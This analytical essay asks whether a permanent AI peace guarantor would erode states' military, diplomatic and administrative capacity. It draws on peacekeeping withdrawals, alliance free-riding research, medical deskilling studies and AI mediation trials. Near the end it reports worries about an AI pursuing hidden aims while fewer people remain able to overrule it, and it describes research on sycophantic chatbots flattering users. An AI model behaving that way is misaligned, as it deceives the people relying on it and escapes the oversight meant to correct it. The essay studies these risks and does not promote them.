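How long outsiders stayed doesn't explain which states survived. They stayed for fifteen years in both Liberia and Haiti, but only Liberia's state survived. The degree of outside control doesn't explain it either. UN officials held complete authority in East Timor, which now governs itself, while Afghanistan had its own president and parliament, and its government still collapsed.

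Whether an armed opponent was ready to take over mattered more. Afghanistan had such an opponent. Liberia had one in the 1990s but not in 2018. Haiti's gangs had no plan to govern, but they had enough guns to stop anyone else from doing so. In East Timor, the threat came from inside the state and faded once leaders had made a deal and had the money to pay for it.

How the guarantor left also seems to have mattered. Liberians practised for two years while the mission was still there. East Timor could call the outsiders back, and they came within days. The Afghans had neither advantage. American commanders had handed over the lead in combat years earlier but kept supplying air power, so the Afghan army never had to show that it could fight without it.

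None of the four cases clearly shows a whole institution losing an ability it had once exercised alone. This gives defenders of a guarantor only limited support, because all four countries had weak or ruined institutions to begin with, so outsiders had little to erode. A night watchman would also protect countries such as Poland and Japan, which have experienced armies and diplomats and so have much more to lose.

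### Missions that left during a war

The UN has closed some missions while fighting continued. Mali's military government withdrew its consent to the UN mission there in June 2023, and the army and Tuareg rebels were soon fighting over the bases the peacekeepers had left. In Darfur, in western Sudan, a joint mission of the UN and the African Union ended at the close of 2020. Attacks on civilians killed more than a hundred people there within weeks, and a much larger war began in 2023.

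These cases show that people often die when protection stops, but they provide much less evidence about whether outside protection causes a state's own institutions to atrophy. Mali's government had lost control of the north before the UN arrived, and Sudan's government had armed the militias that attacked Darfur's villages, so neither was a willing protector whose abilities had declined from disuse. Peacekeepers also need the host government's consent, so a government that wants to act against its enemies without interference can end a mission when civilians most need it.

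### Lebanon

The next large exit, that of the United Nations Interim Force in Lebanon (UNIFIL), is weeks away. The force arrived in 1978, after Israel invaded southern Lebanon to fight Palestinian militants. Since 2006 it has monitored the truce between Israel and Hezbollah, a Lebanese militant group backed by Iran. Israel considers the force a failure because Hezbollah built up its arsenal in the area UNIFIL monitored. UNIFIL's commanders reply that they helped keep the border calm for 17 years, and that disarming Hezbollah was never their job.

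In August 2025 the Security Council voted to end UNIFIL's operations on 31 December 2026. The vote was unanimous but followed sustained American and Israeli pressure, and it gave the troops up to a year to leave, according to Ya Libnan's *Replace UNIFIL with a mission designed to deliver peace* (2026). Lebanon later asked for more time. In August 2026, Naharnet's *'Strong support’ at UN to extend UNIFIL for limited period* (2026) reported that most Council members were in favour, but the American ambassador did not say whether the United States agreed. In November all 15 members reaffirmed their support for the force, according to Naharnet's *UN reaffirms support for force in southern Lebanon* (2026), but the Council's president would not say whether that support extended beyond December.

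On 3 December, UNIFIL's mandate was still due to expire on 31 December, according to NEWSru.co.il's *31 декабря мандат миротворческой миссии UNIFIL истекает, и она покинет Ливан* (2026). The same day, *France Aims to Merge US-Israel-Lebanon Deal With UNSC Resolution 1701* (Ditz, 2026) reported that France was finalising a draft resolution to reconcile the terms of the 2006 truce with an agreement that the United States, Israel and Lebanon reached in June.

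Nobody has agreed on what comes next. The United Nations' *Letter dated 1 June 2026 from the Secretary-General* (2026) offers the Council three possible successors, with about 5,500, 3,400 or 2,000 uniformed personnel. All three would watch the border and give the Lebanese army at least some help, but the smallest could not put itself between the two armies. France and Italy have separately proposed a coalition to support Lebanon, and Germany has suggested looking at a European Union force.

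Lebanon's army was supposed to take over in the south when UNIFIL left, but Hezbollah and Israel went back to war on 2 March 2026. By June the fighting had killed more than 3,400 people in Lebanon, including at least 21 Lebanese soldiers, and the army had pulled back from areas near the border. Israel now occupies large parts of the south. A June agreement would exchange an Israeli withdrawal for Hezbollah's disarmament, but it has stalled, according to ABC News' *UN peacekeepers are preparing to leave southern Lebanon* (2026). Hostilities have fallen a good deal since June, though a UNIFIL spokesperson quoted in Global Issues' *Lebanon* (2026) said peacekeepers still saw Israeli violations every day.

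The unsettled conflict between Israel and Hezbollah will probably explain most of what goes wrong in 2027. Lebanon's government has never had a monopoly on force in the south while UNIFIL has been there, so it would have to build that ability rather than recover it. If Israel and Hezbollah fight again after the peacekeepers leave, that will be weak evidence about whether 48 years of peacekeeping weakened the Lebanese state, because the two also fought while the peacekeepers were there.

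The navy is a better test. UN ships have patrolled off Lebanon since 2006 to help stop weapons smuggling, and have trained Lebanese sailors. Twenty years later, the Secretary-General's letter still described gaps in the navy's ships, surveillance and range, and Lebanon wants a foreign fleet to stay. The navy may never have had enough money, or the government may have spent its money elsewhere because the UN was already doing the job. If Lebanon buys patrol boats and learns to use them soon after the UN ships leave, it was free-riding. If it tries and can't, the UN's help either failed to build that ability or delayed it by two decades.

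## Whether protection from attack leaves states weak

Most protected countries have an ally that promises to help if somebody invades, rather than foreign soldiers keeping their citizens apart. A night watchman would offer Poland or Japan something similar. Economists have asked since the 1960s whether such a promise makes countries neglect their own defence. Some political scientists go further and argue that a state nobody threatens may never develop good courts or tax offices either.

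### Why a small ally might spend nothing

*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) argues that national interest could explain why the United States was paying so much of the cost of defending Western Europe, without any appeal to American virtue or European irresponsibility. An army that deters the Soviet Union from attacking one ally also deters it from attacking the others, and protecting one more member usually costs little. Each ally therefore benefits from what the others spend.

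They imagined two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Suppose the two buy Q units of defence in total, and each unit costs its buyer 1. Big Atlantis values the total at 10·ln(Q) and Little Atlantis at 4·ln(Q), so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. The next unit is worth about 10/Q to Big Atlantis and 4/Q to Little Atlantis, and a country stops buying when that value falls to 1.

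| Situation | Big Atlantis buys | Little Atlantis buys |
|---|---|---|
| No alliance | 10 | 4 |
| Alliance | 10 | 0 |
| Big Atlantis leaves | 10, for itself only | 4 |

Once Big Atlantis has bought 10 units, another is worth only 0.40 to Little Atlantis, so Little Atlantis buys nothing. Together they would do best with 14 units, because at that point another unit is worth exactly 1 to the two combined. The alliance therefore buys too little and divides the cost unevenly. Big Atlantis can't easily demand more from Little Atlantis by threatening to leave, because losing its ally would strengthen their common enemy.

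If Big Atlantis leaves anyway, Little Atlantis buys 4 units, just as it would have if it had never had an ally. It is less safe than before, but only because it is small. This is pure free-riding. But the model leaves out the time it takes to rearm. If Little Atlantis had closed its arms factories and could add only half a unit a year, it would need eight years to get back to 4, and free-riding would have turned into atrophy.

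If a guarantor supplied more than 10 units for free, both countries would buy nothing. The night watchman would put the United States and China in Little Atlantis's position.

Some military spending would continue even then, because armies do more than deter a common enemy. Olson and Zeckhauser gave the example of Portugal, which was using its troops to suppress an independence movement in Angola. In 1964 Portugal had the second-smallest economy in NATO but spent 7.7% of its national income on defence, a larger share than any other member except the United States. If a guarantor stopped every invasion, the armies most likely to survive would be those that governments wanted to use against their own people.

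### Whether allies really free-ride

Olson and Zeckhauser tested their theory on 14 NATO members in 1964. The United States had the largest economy and spent 9.0% of national income on defence, while Luxembourg had the smallest and spent 1.7%. The correlation between the allies' rankings by size of economy and by share of income spent on defence was 0.49, where 1 would mean that the rankings matched exactly and 0 that they were unrelated.

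This is weak evidence of free-riding, because large countries have other reasons to spend more. The United States, for example, kept troops and aircraft carriers around the world, which Denmark had no ambition to do. Plümper and Neumayer (2015), in *Free-riding in alliances*, therefore looked at changes in spending instead of its level. They estimated how much each smaller ally increased its spending between 1956 and 1988 when American spending grew, and when Soviet spending grew even faster. They called an ally a free-rider if its combined response to both was less than proportional.

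By this standard most of the smaller allies were free-riders, but the smallest were no worse than the others. Once Plümper and Neumayer left out Portugal, location explained more than size did. Allies free-rode less if they bordered a country in the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact or were a short distance from one by sea, and more if their capitals were further from Moscow.

Other researchers doubt that free-riding is common. Josh Alley studied 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007 (PoliSciData, *Free-Riding in Alliances?*). He found that states with little economic weight seldom free-ride on their allies, perhaps because allies bargain over who pays (Statecraft Lab, 2021). *What Do We Know about Alliances and Military Spending?* (E-International Relations) calls the evidence "mixed at best", both on free-riding by small allies and on whether stationing American troops in a country makes it spend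 less on its military.

Low spending can also be part of a bargain. Lanoszka argues in *Do Allies Really Free Ride* that if Europeans appear to be free-riding today, it is because they agreed during the Cold War not to acquire nuclear weapons. In that case, they accepted this limit in exchange for American protection. A night watchman would involve a similar bargain, since its founders would want states to agree not to build rival superintelligences.

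*Free Riding Reconsidered* adds that the effect of NATO free-riding is larger in the long run than in the short run. Governments usually start from last year's budget, so they may take years to respond fully to an ally's spending. Studies that look only at year-to-year changes could miss much of the decline in a government's own spending.

Many allies probably spend less on defense because another state protects them, but nobody has shown that the smallest allies take the most advantage. None of these studies measured whether the allies could still have defended themselves if they had wanted to. Europe's rearmament since 2022 is better evidence on that question.

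### What money could and couldn't bring back

European members of NATO spent about 3% of GDP on defence in the late 1980s. They cut their armies after the Soviet Union collapsed, and by 2014 the European allies and Canada were spending 1.40% (NATO, 2025). Russia annexed Crimea that year, and the allies responded by committing to 2%. At a summit in The Hague in 2025, they set a new target of 5% by 2035. At least 3.5% is for core defence and up to 1.5% for related needs such as protecting infrastructure and computer networks (NATO, 2026).

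The table combines NATO's figures with the 2026 estimates in ICDS's *Defence Spending* (2026), from an Estonian research centre.

| Year | Spending by European allies and Canada, in 2021 prices | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $279 billion | 1.40% |
| 2022 | $372 billion | 1.63% |
| 2024 | $482 billion | 1.99% |
| 2025 | $571 billion | 2.3% |
| 2026 (estimate) | $634 billion | 2.53% |

Spending rose by about 70% in the four years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Finland and Sweden joined NATO in that time but accounted for only about $25 billion of the 2025 total. In current prices, the 2026 figure is $777 billion, according to News.at's *Fünf NATO-Mitgliedstaaten erreichen 2026 Fünf-Prozent-Ziel* (2026).

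Tu.no's *Rapport* (2026) notes that the increase has begun to slow, from 19% in 2025 to 11% in 2026. NATO also estimated in 2025 that every ally with an army would reach 2% of GDP that year, but ICDS reports that Czechia, Slovenia and Albania fell short once governments counted their actual spending.

The countries that rearmed fastest are mostly those nearest Russia. Lithuania spent 0.88% of GDP on defense in 2014 and expects to spend 5.33% in 2026, a larger share than the United States. In 2025 Norway became the first European ally on record to spend more per person on defense than the United States, according to the Atlantic Council's *NATO defense spending tracker* (2025). This pattern fits Plümper and Neumayer's finding about distance from Moscow much better than the idea that small countries free-ride the most.

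In the Atlantis example, a greater threat wouldn't by itself make Little Atlantis pay for defense. If the enemy became twice as dangerous to both countries, Big Atlantis would buy 20 units and Little Atlantis would still buy none. Little Atlantis would start paying only if it needed more than Big Atlantis provides, perhaps because it is closer to the enemy or doubts that Big Atlantis will defend it. Both probably apply in Europe. Europe has shown that defense budgets can recover, but it hasn't yet shown that its armies could manage alone, because the Americans haven't left.

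Some forces were also available quickly. CNA's *Europeans fill most gaps left by US in NATO defence plans* (2026) reports that in July 2026 NATO's top commander, the American general Alexus Grynkewich, said Europeans had filled most of the gaps the United States left in the alliance's defence plans "in a matter of weeks". Governments can fill such gaps by assigning units they already have, which is what free-riders would be expected to do when their protector steps back.

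Ammunition took longer. In March 2023 the European Union promised Ukraine a million artillery shells within a year, but it delivered about half of them on time because factories had closed production lines and explosives were scarce. NATO's account of its role in defence production describes a plan the alliance adopted in 2023 to combine members' orders and fix problems in the arms industry.

People are harder to replace than shells. An army can train a private in months, but a colonel needs about twenty years of experience. Germany suspended conscription in 2011 and closed the local offices that registered and examined recruits. The European Union's defence commissioner now wants Europe to be able to deploy about 100,000 troops rapidly, but experts quoted in Euronews' *Europe's military buildup runs into a recruitment crunch* (2026) warn of recruitment problems. In November, Euronews' *Europe's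 rearmament faces a reality check, leaked EU document reveals* (2026) reported that a draft European Commission plan cast doubt on the bloc's 2030 defence goals despite record spending.

Command may take the longest to build. Every supreme commander of NATO's forces in Europe since 1951 has been American, and European armies rely heavily on American satellites, refuelling aircraft and long-range missiles. Much of this is ability Europeans never built rather than lost. West Germany, for instance, created its army in the 1950s to fight under NATO command, so it had no independent command system to let decay.

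Europe's shell shortage looks like atrophy, since these countries once made plenty of shells and couldn't do so again when they needed to. But protection may not have caused it. The United States, which has no protector, was making only about 14,000 large shells a month before the war in Ukraine, enough to supply Ukraine's guns for a few days. The United States and Europe had both stopped expecting a long land war. A night watchman would remove that expectation everywhere, so military industries could decline even in countries that had never relied on others for their defense.

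### The claim that war builds states

Losing a shell factory does limited harm if courts and parliaments keep working. But the sociologist Charles Tilly wrote in 1975 that "war made the state, and the state made war," which is a reason to think that these institutions depend on war too.

Medieval lords typically owed their superiors forty days of military service a year, and armies seldom had more than several thousand men, according to *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 5*, a discussion of a book about borders (Van Evera, Kacowicz and colleagues, 2012). Rulers who wanted larger, permanent armies needed money. To raise it, they had to count people and land, hire tax collectors and settle disputes over who owed what, and they often had to bargain with assemblies that demanded something in return. Rulers who failed lost their territory to those who succeeded. By Tilly's count, Europe had about 500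 more or less independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900.

Brandenburg-Prussia is a standard example of Tilly's theory that war builds states. In 1640 it was a scattered territory that foreign armies had overrun, and it had a few thousand soldiers. A century later it had about 80,000. The officials who supplied the army also collected taxes, and they gradually took over much of the civil administration. But the rulers stripped the local assemblies of most of their power to refuse taxes. War made the Prussian state more capable while leaving its people with less say in how they were governed, so even if Tilly's theory is entirely right, the state-building it describes could weaken self-governance.

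The political scientist Jeffrey Herbst applied the theory to Africa, where most states gained independence with borders that Europeans had drawn. In 1964 the Organisation of African Unity agreed to respect those borders. Herbst argued that African rulers therefore had little to fear from their neighbours and could survive without taxing the countryside or winning over its people. Many relied on customs duties and foreign aid instead. Miguel Centeno made a related argument about Latin America. He argued that governments that did go to war often paid for it with foreign loans and customs revenue, so they ended up in debt without having built up their ability to collect taxes.

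In *Good Fences, Bad Neighbors* (2012), Boaz Atzili argues that when states agree not to change borders by force, strong neighbours have one less reason to fight. Weak states survive when a stronger neighbour would once have conquered them, but their rulers have little reason to strengthen them. Some then collapse into civil war, and refugees, rebels and greedy neighbours spread the fighting across the border. Atzili compares Prussia and nineteenth-century Argentina, which grew stronger while borders could still move, with Congo and Lebanon, which stayed weak after borders had become fixed.

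A night watchman would enforce fixed borders more strictly than any treaty, so the first half of Atzili's argument applies to it directly. It would stop neighbours from invading a failing state, but the state might still fail. But its effect would be smaller than the contrast between old Prussia and modern Congo suggests, because most states already have fixed borders. Griffiths notes in *Book Review* that states have rarely seized territory since 1945. Any weakness that comes from never fearing conquest should therefore already be visible in much of the world.

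Among Van Evera and colleagues, Arie Kacowicz wasn't convinced that fixed borders are a major cause of state weakness. He thought that a state's wars were explained more by its strength than by whether its borders could move. He also disputed the Argentine case. Argentina did become stronger after 1880, but not mainly through territorial wars with other countries, and he described its territory as shrinking.

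Congo is a doubtful example as well. Belgium had governed it harshly and trained hardly any Congolese for senior posts before leaving in 1960. Congo's rulers after independence could also fund themselves from copper and diamonds. When Rwanda and Uganda invaded in the late 1990s, the government did not respond by building an effective tax system. Poland-Lithuania, another of Atzili's cases, faced much the same neighbours as Prussia, but a single member of its parliament could block a decision, and its nobles resisted paying for a large army. By 1795 its neighbours had divided up the whole country.

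Tilly's theory easily explains Poland's fate, because it predicts that badly organised states will disappear. These disappearances also make war a poor method of reform. If only about one in twenty of Europe's political units survived, most people whose rulers lost got a stronger state only by becoming subjects of another one. An AI-enforced peace might remove an incentive to build institutions, but it would also protect countries that would have failed to build them even under threat of attack.

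### Institutions that grew without the threat

West Germany and Japan built strong democracies while the United States protected them. West Germany's constitutional court, which opened in 1951, blocked Chancellor Konrad Adenauer's plan for a national television channel in 1961, and the government obeyed. His party lost power in 1969. Japan's 1947 constitution renounced war, and for decades the country spent only about 1% of GDP on defence. It still introduced universal health insurance, collected taxes effectively and developed independent courts. One party has dominated Japanese politics, but it handed over power peacefully in 1993 and 2009.

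West Germany is a weaker counterexample than it appears, because American protection did not remove the danger from Soviet tanks across the border. Olson and Zeckhauser put West Germany's defence spending at 5.5% of national income in 1964, and the country later had nearly half a million soldiers. West Germany shows that people can govern themselves well while depending on an ally, but not that they can do so without an enemy. Japan is closer to an example of good self-government without an enemy. Both countries also had capable states before 1945, so their success is better evidence about rebuilding institutions than about creating them.

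José Figueres abolished Costa Rica's army in 1948, after winning a short civil war. Exiles attacked from Nicaragua soon afterwards and again in 1955, and both times Costa Rica turned to the other American states for help. The United States sold it four fighter planes for a dollar each. Costa Ricans have chosen every president since 1953 in competitive elections, while the armies of neighbouring countries repeatedly overthrew governments. Giving up military power did not stop Costa Rica's courts and parliament from developing, though the country may have been able to do without an army because it was already more democratic than its neighbours.

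Costa Rica also kept some practice at handling foreign disputes. When Nicaragua sent troops to disputed wetland in 2010, Costa Rica took the dispute to the International Court of Justice, which ruled in its favour in 2015. Iceland, a founding member of NATO that has no army, fought a series of fishing disputes with Britain using coastguard ships and threats to close an American base. By 1976 Britain had accepted Iceland's claim to a 200-mile fishing zone. Both governments could still bargain while relying on others for protection, though both had something real to lose in these disputes.

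Botswana is an African counterexample to Herbst's argument that secure borders leave states weak. Its borders were as fixed as Congo's, and it had no army from independence in 1966 until 1977, but it built courts and a civil service that managed its diamond income unusually well. Long-established chiefs' assemblies and a run of capable leaders probably helped more than any threat of attack could have.

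Taxation provides another test, because Tilly thought rulers had built tax systems mainly to pay for war. Taxes no longer depend on that purpose, since they did not fall when Europe cut its armies after the Cold War. In 2014 Denmark spent 1.15% of GDP on defence and collected nearly half of GDP in taxes, mostly for pensions, health care and schools. Governments now have a reason to maintain their tax systems because voters want these services.

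Threats may matter more for creating a state than for maintaining one. A long peace would probably leave Danish courts and tax offices as capable as before. The effect is harder to predict for a country that has never had good courts or tax offices. Botswana and Costa Rica show that such countries can build them without a threat of conquest, but many others with equally secure borders have not.

### Whether losing an army would matter

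An effective guarantor would most clearly reduce a state's military capacity, as the capacity model suggested. But a country could lose its army without becoming less safe, as long as the guarantor kept protecting it. It would have more to spend on other things, and no army officers who could overthrow its government. Keeping the army also wouldn't answer the objection about domination, which applies equally to countries with and without one.

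A government would still need some people with military knowledge to check the guarantor's account of any attack it said it had prevented. A few hundred analysts and historians might be enough, and they would cost far less than an army. But they would have studied war without ever serving in a force that might have to fight one, and how good their judgment would be after fifty years is hard to know.

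Lacking an army would matter most if the guarantor failed. Even a 1% chance of failure each year adds up to about 40% over fifty years. European governments have had four years to rearm while American troops stayed on the continent, but an AI might fail without warning. An army that looks strong can also collapse once its protector stops helping, as Afghanistan's did.

If enforcement ended, no country could launch a large invasion the next day, but countries would rearm at different speeds. One with chemical plants, drone factories and a space programme might have a usable force within a year, while Costa Rica would have almost nothing. Governments that expected a rival to rearm first would have reason to strike before the rival finished. Fearon's commitment problem would return at a time when few governments had anyone with experience of managing a military crisis.

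## How an AI guarantor would differ from human ones

The guarantors in the historical cases were all people, who get tired, cost money and answer to voters or governments at home. An AI without those limits could protect people more dependably. But those limits are also why human guarantors leave, so people living under an AI guarantor might never have to manage without it.

### A guarantor that might never leave

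The Taliban could wait for American forces to leave, but aggressors couldn't wait out a permanent AI guarantor. They would therefore have less reason to keep an army ready, and investors would have less reason to avoid border regions. Countries would also avoid the risky months after a withdrawal. An AI's commitment wouldn't fade, and it might cost far less to run than the armies it replaced. Its founders could still retire it, but under Neyman's rules the major powers would have to agree.

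The drawback is that nobody would find out how much ability people had lost. In the toy model, capacity declined over decades. None of the international missions in the historical cases governed a country for that long and then left, so these cases can't rule out a slow decline that takes two generations to become obvious.

An AI guarantor would not tire, but it could still get worse at its job. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medicine, notes that a system's accuracy can slip unnoticed when its new patients differ from those in its training data. For example, when outside researchers tested a program that hospitals were already using to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, it scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Human guarantors usually fail in public, as when troops retreat or a government announces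 a withdrawal. But an AI that had become worse at recognising preparations for a new kind of attack might seem to be working until the attack came.

### No independent state left to learn from

Countries that had to rebuild a government have learned from countries whose governments had kept working. Foreign officials trained the Timorese, and American officers trained the Afghan army. A guarantor that covered every country would let armies shrink everywhere. After fifty years, there might be no officer left who had commanded troops in a war. If the founders made an exception for Taiwan, the last armies preparing seriously for war might be on either side of the Taiwan Strait.

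In the version of the toy model where new officials learn from skilled ones, some of the teachers can be foreign. Suppose that each year foreign teachers close 1% of the gap between a country's capacity and the maximum. In a country that settles a fifth of its own disputes, capacity then stabilises at 0.31 instead of falling to zero. A country that starts with almost no capacity (0.01) and resumes settling all its own disputes gets halfway to its old level in about fifteen years instead of thirty. Both improvements depend on somebody outside the country still having the skill.

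If the AI only kept the peace, the shortage of teachers would mostly affect defence. Denmark, for example, would still have judges, and a country with failing courts could ask them for help. If the AI also did the work of courts, good judges might become scarce everywhere at once.

The AI might be able to teach these skills itself. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who trained with an AI that points out growths in the bowel later did better on quality measures than doctors who trained without one, but the study covered only six doctors. If the guarantor were the only teacher left, losing it would also leave people without a teacher when they most needed one.

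### Doctors' skills after working with AI

Nobody has lived under an AI guarantor, but researchers have begun to measure how working with AI affects professionals. Much of this research concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. An AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In one randomised trial that Sánchez cites, this raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

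Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, measured how well doctors performed without AI after they had started working with it. Four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021, and from then on the date determined whether an examination used it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

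The later group of patients was slightly younger and included more men. The drop remained when the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences between the patients may have affected the result. Zhou also points out that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. The average number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, hardly changed.

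In June 2026 a Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
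|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with less experience | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more experience | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Once the researchers had allowed for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse at the end than at the start. Individually, six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differed because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Doctors may search less carefully while they are used to having help, then recover once they know it is gone. That would be closer to free-riding than to atrophy. But the experienced Norwegians gained nothing from the AI, so they had little reason to rely on it. Most of the doctors used it for months, and some of the less experienced ones did very few examinations after it was gone. The trial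 therefore provides little evidence about doctors who have relied on a useful machine for twenty years.

The Polish researchers could look for a decline only because the centres switched the AI off on some days. Nobody would want to switch off an AI that guarantees peace, even for a day, to test how well governments manage without it.

### Flattering advice in a quarrel

An AI guarantor would need no military bases or friendly ministers, so it could avoid the mixed motives that undermine human trustees. It might also be harder to bribe or wear down. But today's AI systems have their own bias toward telling users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy.

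In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from an online forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

In one of their experiments, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a flattering version were afterwards 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship than those who got a non-flattering one. In two further experiments, people imagined being in somebody else's quarrel and read a single reply. Flattering replies reduced their willingness to make amends by 28% and 21%. An earlier version of the paper, by Cheng, Lee and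 colleagues (2025), reported that flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

Flattery affected people equally whether they thought the advice came from a machine or a human, but it affected them more if they considered the adviser objective. A guarantor with a reputation for perfect fairness could therefore do more harm than an obviously biased one if it flattered the governments that consulted it.

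Suppose two countries are dividing something worth 100, and each would lose 10 if the talks failed and a court decided. If each expects the court to award it 50, each will accept anything above 40, so many splits would satisfy both. If flattering advisers raise both expectations to 62, each will hold out for at least 52. Those minimums add up to 104, so the countries can't agree, even though neither has become more aggressive.

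Later work in 2026 supports only part of this picture. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,364 people took part in a three-week trial, most of them discussing personal matters with a chatbot every other day. By the end, users of a flattering chatbot were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of a neutral chatbot, though they spent just as much time with other people. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a flattering AI did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less, so people may become surer of their own case without thinking worse of their opponent.

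People may also not do what they tell researchers they intend to do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how to split a possible £97 prize between themselves and a malaria charity. They preferred ChatGPT's advice to another person's, but neither kind of advice changed how they split the money.

Much of this harm depends on how the AI is designed. In both sets of experiments, a neutral chatbot affected people less than a flattering one. *Tailored to you* (2026) found that after a week of asking a chatbot for advice, people were more comfortable consulting it than consulting friends or experts. Users of the standard version had become less comfortable asking other people, but users of a version personalised through a survey had not. Designers could make a guarantor neutral, but governments might still choose flattering advisers. When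 Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three styles of chatbot, 54.6% preferred to keep using the flattering one.

### AI as a mediator

AI can also help people agree. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) discusses the Habermas Machine, a system that researchers at Google DeepMind tested in Britain and described in 2024. Members of a small group each write a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One AI model drafts perhaps 32 statements that the group might accept. Another predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose a winner. The members then criticise the winning statement, and the machine revises it.

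People endorsed the AI's statements more than those of human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements. The lead was modest, but the AI took seconds while the human mediators took several minutes.

The system also shows why impartiality is hard to define. Its first drafts weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but after the round of criticism it gave minorities more than their share. People would disagree about whether that is fair, and a guarantor dividing a river between a large country and a small one would face the same choice. The designers can partly control this by changing the voting rule. But a rule based on how strongly people feel might reward those who exaggerate, as Tessler and colleagues warn, and governments would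 quickly learn to do so.

Other trials have had mixed but often encouraging results. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in a divisive online conversation an AI assistant that suggested messages. That person's partner rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views, although neither changed their position on policy. *GroupEnvoy* (2026) cites a study in Afghanistan in which an AI that led discussions between ethnic groups reduced anxiety and prejudice. But in *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), an experiment with 527 Americans, talking with an AI did not consistently improve attitudes towards political opponents more than the alternatives did. The effect depended on how the researchers designed the conversation.

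Whether these tools would keep people in practice depends on which part of the work they take over. The people in Argyle's trial could rewrite or ignore each suggestion, so they still had to decide what to say. Users of the Habermas Machine state and defend their own views, but the machine finds the compromise, which human mediators spend years learning to do. Neither trial tested whether people were better or worse at reaching agreement later without the AI.

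### From individuals to institutions

These experiments followed individuals for minutes, weeks or months. Institutions can keep working even if many individuals lose skills. A foreign ministry may need only a few dozen excellent negotiators, and it can keep them in practice even if most citizens rely on chatbots to resolve personal disputes. If a flattering AI tells a minister that the country is in the right, the minister will still hear from lawyers, generals and the opposition, whose jobs include disagreeing, though they offer less protection if they all consult the same AI.

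Institutions can also lose abilities that individuals still have. The Norwegian doctors could go back to working unaided because their hospitals still had patients and equipment for them. A negotiator can't go back to a department the government has closed, and students won't train for a job that no longer exists. Mill feared this kind of loss, which colonoscopy studies can't measure. Testing officials one by one also wouldn't reveal what Yao calls capacity dissolution, in which the work still gets done but people can no longer challenge it.

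Skill at bargaining is also partly relative. If diplomats everywhere got worse together, no country would lose an advantage over another, although all of them might take longer to reach agreements. Medicine is different, because a patient suffers if a doctor misses a growth, however good other doctors are. The experiments are good evidence that people rely on AI and that flattery can make them more stubborn, but much weaker evidence that courts or foreign ministries would decay as a result.

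### How a narrow guarantor could widen

Governments might gradually turn a narrow guarantor into a broad one just by asking it for help, especially if it did the work better than their own officials.

In the only randomised trial of open-ended medical diagnosis that Sánchez found, doctors working from written cases scored 74% on their own and 76% with access to GPT-4, an AI model released in 2023. GPT-4 scored 92% by itself. A hospital that looked only at these scores might conclude that involving its doctors made diagnoses worse. A government that compared an AI's draft treaty with its ministry's might conclude the same about the ministry. Each decision to skip the ministry could be sensible, but together they would leave it with nothing to do.

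Designers of AI mediation are already considering a similar step. *Habermolt* (2026) observes that people who use an AI mediator still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, which limits how many will take part. It explores AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. These would bring far more views into a discussion, but people would lose the practice in arguing that they still get with the Habermas Machine.

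The governments with the most to gain from an AI guarantor are often the least able to supervise it. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) examines civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts that are not between great powers. In 2024 there were 61 active conflicts involving at least one state, the most since records began in 1946. A long war uses up a fragile state's money, staff and political attention, so its leaders have good reason to let AI take over administration, intelligence and coordination. Fewer people are then left to notice the AI's mistakes or overrule it.

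Kempkey and colleagues mainly worry that such an AI might pursue hidden aims, and they call this part of their argument speculative. But even a perfectly loyal AI could leave a country without experienced officials. If a new state lets a machine run its tax office from the first day, none of its citizens will ever have run one. The state would have failed to build that capacity, as happened with much of Afghanistan's army, rather than let it decay.

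AI might also make weak governments stronger. Kempkey and colleagues suggest that it could improve record-keeping and coordination and reduce corruption, though they consider this even more speculative. They think the result depends on whether AI mostly helps officials or replaces them. For example, a program that checked the payroll might have exposed the Afghan soldiers who existed only on paper while leaving Afghan commanders to run the army, but one that chose where to send the troops would have taken over part of their job.

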